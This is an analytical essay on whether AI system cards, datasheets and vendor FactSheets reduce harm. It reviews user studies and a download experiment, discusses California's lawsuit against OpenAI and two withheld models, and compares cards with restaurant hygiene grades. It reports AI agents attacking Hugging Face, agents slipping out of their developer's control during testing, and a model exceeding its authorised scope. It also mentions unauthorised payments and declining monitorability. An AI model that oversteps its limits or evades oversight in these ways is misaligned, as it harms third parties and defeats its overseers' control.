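Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and his action so far concerns a different matter. Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over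 Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Disclosure is nevertheless part of the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

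According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. For unreleased models, SB 53 requires only confidential reports to the state, so even a complete system card for Astra could have left these incidents out.

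## Whether documentation changes outcomes

A system card or a provenance audit reduces harm only if somebody acts differently because of it. The author has to write down the relevant fact, somebody has to read it, understand it and use it in a decision, and that decision has to prevent harm. For example, if every card included a certain warning, but only half of deployers read it and half of those understood it, and half of those who understood it changed their product, the warning would change the product of only one deployer in eight.

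Most of the research covers the early steps, in which documentation is written and read. Researchers can count the sections in a card or watch an engineer read one, but they can rarely observe the decision that follows, and any accidents the card helps prevent go unrecorded.

### Getting the facts written down

Without a legal duty, most developers write little about what could go wrong. In *What's documented in AI?*, an earlier version of their study of 32,111 Hugging Face cards, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that only 17.4 per cent had a section on limitations and 15.4 per cent had one on evaluation. The share with a limitations section was falling. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39 per cent had a limitations section, and about nine in ten of those included a disclaimer, which protects the developer at least as much as the user.

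Companies' own cards were somewhat fuller. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 model documents against 22 questions based on the original model card proposal, and company cards ranked first on 11 of them. Across all the documents, though, only 32 per cent mentioned uses to avoid, 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10 per cent gave measurements to support that discussion. Dataset documentation seems no better. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who documented data mostly ad hoc.

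Bhat and colleagues then tested whether software could prompt people to write better cards. Their tool, DocML, displays the sections of a model card beside the programmer's code, explains what belongs in each one, and warns of empty sections before the programmer exports the card. They randomly split 16 people with model-building experience into two groups of eight, one with the tool and one without. Everyone received an incomplete model card and had to choose a model, complete its documentation, then build a second model and update the card.

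Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs, and none of the eight without it did. This is promising, but if the tool had no effect, all three would still fall in the same group by chance about 20 per cent of the time. The tool didn't help people correct mistakes. The card contained three statements that contradicted the code, and the group with DocML fixed nine of a possible 24 errors, compared with ten in the other group.

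The experiment may understate the effect a tool like DocML could have in ordinary work, because both groups had just learned about model cards, so even the group without the tool had been reminded of them. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, whose value depends on whether people still respond to them months later, when a deadline is near.

### The download experiment

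The largest experiment on the effect of model cards measured downloads. In October 2022, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card, but those models received 90.5 per cent of all downloads. Developers may put more effort into documenting models that are already popular, so this doesn't show that cards attract users.

To separate the two explanations, Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

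| Batch | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | 95% interval | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5 to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6 to +47.5% | Not significant |

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within the three weeks after both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. The difference is more likely due to the small number of models, since a few that happened to become popular could have raised the second batch's average.

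The overall result depends heavily on how one combines the batches. A simple average over the 42 models gives a rise in downloads of about 12 per cent, but giving the more precise batch more weight reduces this to about 3 per cent, close to the change in the first comparison group. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

Even a reliable increase in downloads would be hard to interpret. A good card should attract people whose use suits the model and deter others, so more downloads could mean that people chose better or just that they felt more confident. Liang and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone read the cards or what people did with the models afterwards.

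### Readers who couldn't tell what the model did

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested readers' understanding more directly. They asked 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree in it to explore the card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was some kind of general text classifier, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three who answered correctly weren't confident in their answer.

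The analysts then tried an interactive version, designed with advice from ten experts. It began with a plain summary, explained the technical terms, warned when a result came from a small group, and let readers enter their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

This comparison is biased towards the new card, because everyone saw the standard one first and already knew more about the model when they read the second. People's predictions about what they will use at work are also unreliable. But the order can't explain why people failed to understand the standard card, since they read it first. That failure is the more important result, because a warning about a model is of little use to somebody who doesn't know what the model is for.

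The interactive card helped less with ethics and safety. It included sentences designed to reveal unfair treatment of particular groups, but only four analysts thought these features could start a discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Two objected to adding more specific safety advice, saying it could give readers a false sense of security.

Today's system cards are much longer than the one these analysts struggled with, so a general reader is unlikely to do better with them. A large deployer, however, can give a card to a specialist. The bank's risk team might fully understand OpenAI's card. The result would then depend on whether the team can influence the chatbot's design.

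### From noticing a problem to acting on it

The best experiment on how readers use documentation concerns datasheets. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a fictional assignment from a jewellery chain, which wanted software to recognise known thieves on its security cameras and detect suspicious behaviour. Boyd supplied 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data, and chose them so that about 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed white people.

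Boyd randomly gave 11 of the participants a datasheet as well. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions that gradually moved closer to ethics. This let Boyd distinguish people who noticed a problem on their own from those who mentioned one only when asked.

| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
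| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question on ethics | 1 | 3 |
| Only when asked about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it, and the one who didn't was the only participant who never raised a problem. Four people first noticed a problem while reading the datasheet. One engineer had been joking that most of it was irrelevant, then reached a question about the effects on the people in the photographs and admitted to "starting to feel uncomfortable".

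The result is encouraging but uncertain. If datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large (seven of 11 against four of 12) about 22 per cent of the time. Boyd's datasheet also pointed out two of the problems, by stating that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people in them hadn't necessarily consented. A vaguer datasheet might have prompted fewer people to notice them. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had made race and policing unusually prominent, which may have helped people in both groups notice the problems.

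There was little evidence that the datasheet changed decisions. Many participants worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered acting on those concerns. Others proposed finding a different dataset or having a person check the software's matches. The only participant who considered stopping the project had no datasheet. Participants had only 25 minutes to decide, and none had to persuade a manager or customer or work within a budget.

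*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an online study with a task closer to a decision. Participants read either a card or a longer report about an AI system. Developers then emailed an ethics committee to recommend or oppose the system, while members of the public emailed the organisation using it, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. This kind of task can test whether readers can use a document to make an argument, although the emails did not affect any real system.

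### What buyers get from vendors

Documentation could affect a real decision in government purchasing, where an agency must choose whether to sign a contract. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies the AI FactSheet, a form that agencies send to companies that want to sell them AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the form. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as the system's data, testing and intended use. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

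Agencies need information about the AI systems they use. Kuehnert and colleagues cite earlier research, based on open-records requests to 42 American agencies, that found the agencies lacked basic facts about these systems, such as what training data the developers had used.

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector, and reviewed 39 completed FactSheets. The agencies wanted the FactSheets to help them investigate a product before buying it. Vendors often treated them as marketing, or as an obligation that carried little risk. Many answers therefore lacked the detail on design, testing and oversight that an agency would need to decide. Vendors also withheld information because they feared lawsuits, competitors and misinterpretation, and saw little reward for saying more.

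The Coalition requires vendors to submit a form to join, and it publishes completed forms in a searchable register. It checks mainly whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. Agencies can read the forms, but staff without technical training often can't judge them.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that the form does help agencies and vendors start a conversation and agree on what they are discussing, and they recommend combining it with demonstrations, tests or outside evaluation. This is probably the most realistic role for a transparency note too. The benefits agency could use Microsoft's warning about languages other than English to ask for Spanish test results, and refuse to buy without them.

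The study is limited because many of the people interviewed came from organisations in the Coalition, which are presumably more interested in AI governance than most. It also covers vendors' answers to a government form, not the system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic. But it is some of the best evidence on how buyers use a developer's own account of its product, and it shows that the buyer's power to ask further questions matters as much as the form.

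### Two models held back

Developers themselves make the most consequential decision, which is whether to release a model. In 2026, two of them held back a model they could have sold.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests.

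| Possible cause | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Likely: Anthropic's stated reason was a dangerous ability, and the UK AI Security Institute also found that the model could complete a simulated cyberattack. | Likely: the reported reason was a failure in internal tests. |
| **Publication** | Little sign of it: Anthropic published a system card for a model that the public couldn't use. | Little sign of it: the decision became public through the press. |
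| **Law** | Unlikely as a direct cause: California's SB 53 requires disclosure, even for a release to selected customers, but not official approval. | Possible indirectly: California was already investigating OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. |
| **Commercial motives** | Possible: a limited release saves computing power, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention. | Possible: customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. |

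Testing is the best explanation for both decisions, though the evidence comes mostly from the companies or from reports about them. By July, Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general release with expanded safeguards. That fits the explanation that it had been waiting for better protection, but a company waiting for more computing power might have done the same.

Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate for GPT-6.1 Astra because both favor the same precautions. The bank doesn't want a chatbot that makes payments without permission, whether or not anyone calls this a safety problem. An incident during a state investigation would also have harmed OpenAI more than one a year earlier. Still, delaying the release would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its competitors were releasing new models that month.

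Neither case shows that a published document changed a release decision. The tests came before the documents, and a company can run tests without publishing the results. Publication may still have had an indirect effect. Staff may have tested more thoroughly because they knew outsiders would read the results, or an earlier public promise may have made a bad result harder to ignore. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity comes closest to showing an indirect effect, because OpenAI had already published a framework that promised stronger safeguards at that level. But it might have restricted the model without that promise.

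Published system cards are a biased sample of test results. Companies normally publish a card when they release a model, so a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company may never get one. Someone who read every card would see very few cases in which testing stopped a release, and could wrongly conclude that the tests never matter. Developers could correct this by publishing a short notice whenever they abandon or postpone a release for safety reasons, giving the test, the result and the threshold they had set beforehand.

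### What outsiders did with the documents

Outsiders have produced some results that can be traced to a particular document or audit. LAION withdrew LAION-5B because of Stanford's audit, and companies gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index facts they had never published. Crisan and colleagues cite research in which public audits of AI products reduced bias at the companies they named, compared with those they didn't. That research comes closer than any of the experiments on cards to showing reduced harm, because it measured a change in the products.

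In all three cases, an outsider investigated or asked the questions. The effects of developers' own documents are harder to establish. For example, Anthropic widened its evidence on research ability after Mowshowitz criticised its reliance on a staff survey. His criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to replace a weak method, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

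Outsiders have also used published documents to make complaints. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework that promised them. The accusation has not led to a penalty so far. Researchers used the card for OpenAI's abuse-image classifier to question the company about its lower detection rate for Black children. A platform can respond to that figure by adding a second detection tool, but it isn't known whether any has.

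Documentation may have other benefits that nobody has recorded. A deployer may have read about a model's weakness and chosen a different one, or an engineer may have fixed a fault because it would have appeared in the next system card. Neither would normally announce it. Researchers could look for such effects by asking deployers to record which documents they consulted before each purchase and what they changed as a result.

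### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics regard system cards as safetywashing, which makes a company look safe without making its models any safer. The FactSheet study supports part of this charge, since it found vendors using a safety document to advertise. The download experiment also supports part of it, because if cards do increase downloads, a developer has a commercial reason to publish one even if it has no interest in safety.

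The charge that companies publish system cards only for appearances fits the major developers less well, because their cards include bad results that such a company would leave out. OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's decline in monitorability, and Anthropic disclosed that its tests were saturated. These admissions make the cards more credible, but they don't make the models safer, because both companies released the models anyway.

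Defenders of system cards reply that a developer has to run tests before it can report them. This is true of an honest card, but a developer can also leave the section on tests empty, as most developers on Hugging Face do. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, the prompts led some people to write about ethics, which isn't the same as testing a model for unfair results. The need to do the work first is stronger where the law requires particular content. A large developer in California that had not assessed catastrophic risk would have nothing to summarise in its transparency report, and would face a penalty if it invented an assessment.

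Defenders also argue that a card puts statements on record that others can hold the developer to. How well this works depends on the wording. OpenAI's promise of risk tiers is specific enough for an outsider to check, but its promise to limit any further decline in monitorability isn't. A company that expects critics to quote its promises also has a reason to write vaguer ones. Vendors in the FactSheet study held back partly because they feared legal trouble.

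The charge of safetywashing is therefore too broad as a general claim, but it is fair in particular cases. A company is safetywashing if it uses a card to reassure people about something its tests didn't measure, or if it would have released the model regardless of the results. Readers can often check the first condition from the card, but they can rarely check the second unless the company announced beforehand what result would stop a release.

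### What happened with restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are a useful comparison because researchers have studied them for more than twenty years. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their latest inspection result as a letter grade in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B, and the 70s a C.

The conditions for disclosure were close to ideal. Public inspectors graded every restaurant on the same scale, and customers could understand the grade at a glance, just before they chose where to eat. If they didn't like it, they could usually go somewhere else nearby.

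*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. For years, this was a leading example of disclosure that worked.

Later research cast doubt on the last of these findings. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a salmonella outbreak had raised illness in southern California before the grades began. Much of the apparent improvement came from the end of the outbreak, and the paper found no convincing evidence that grading had reduced illness. Even with a simple label that people saw and used, it was hard to show that harm had fallen.

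Grading can also change how inspectors behave. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A, so customers could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection, and the city diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to disputes over grades.

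System cards are at a disadvantage compared with restaurant grades, because restaurants can't set their own grading standards. An AI developer chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and can later revise it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. Cards are also long and hard to compare.

The two kinds of disclosure also differ in who bears the risk. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade risks their own health. A bad chatbot can harm the bank's customers, and the bank can lose their business, so it has some reason to read about factual errors. But a hospital whose computers are attacked with the help of an AI model probably never bought that model or saw its card. Better-informed buyers would do little to protect the hospital, because the attacker is also a buyer and may want the ability that the card lists as a risk.

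Disclosure could still help the hospital through regulators, insurers or the developer's own release decision. These readers need test results they can check, rather than a letter grade, and the power to act on those results. A few expert readers with that power could achieve more than thousands of customers without it. For ordinary deployers, a short label might be useful if an outside body measured the same few things for every model, such as how often an agent takes unauthorised actions. The body would have to change its tests regularly, because most models would soon get the top grade on a fixed set.
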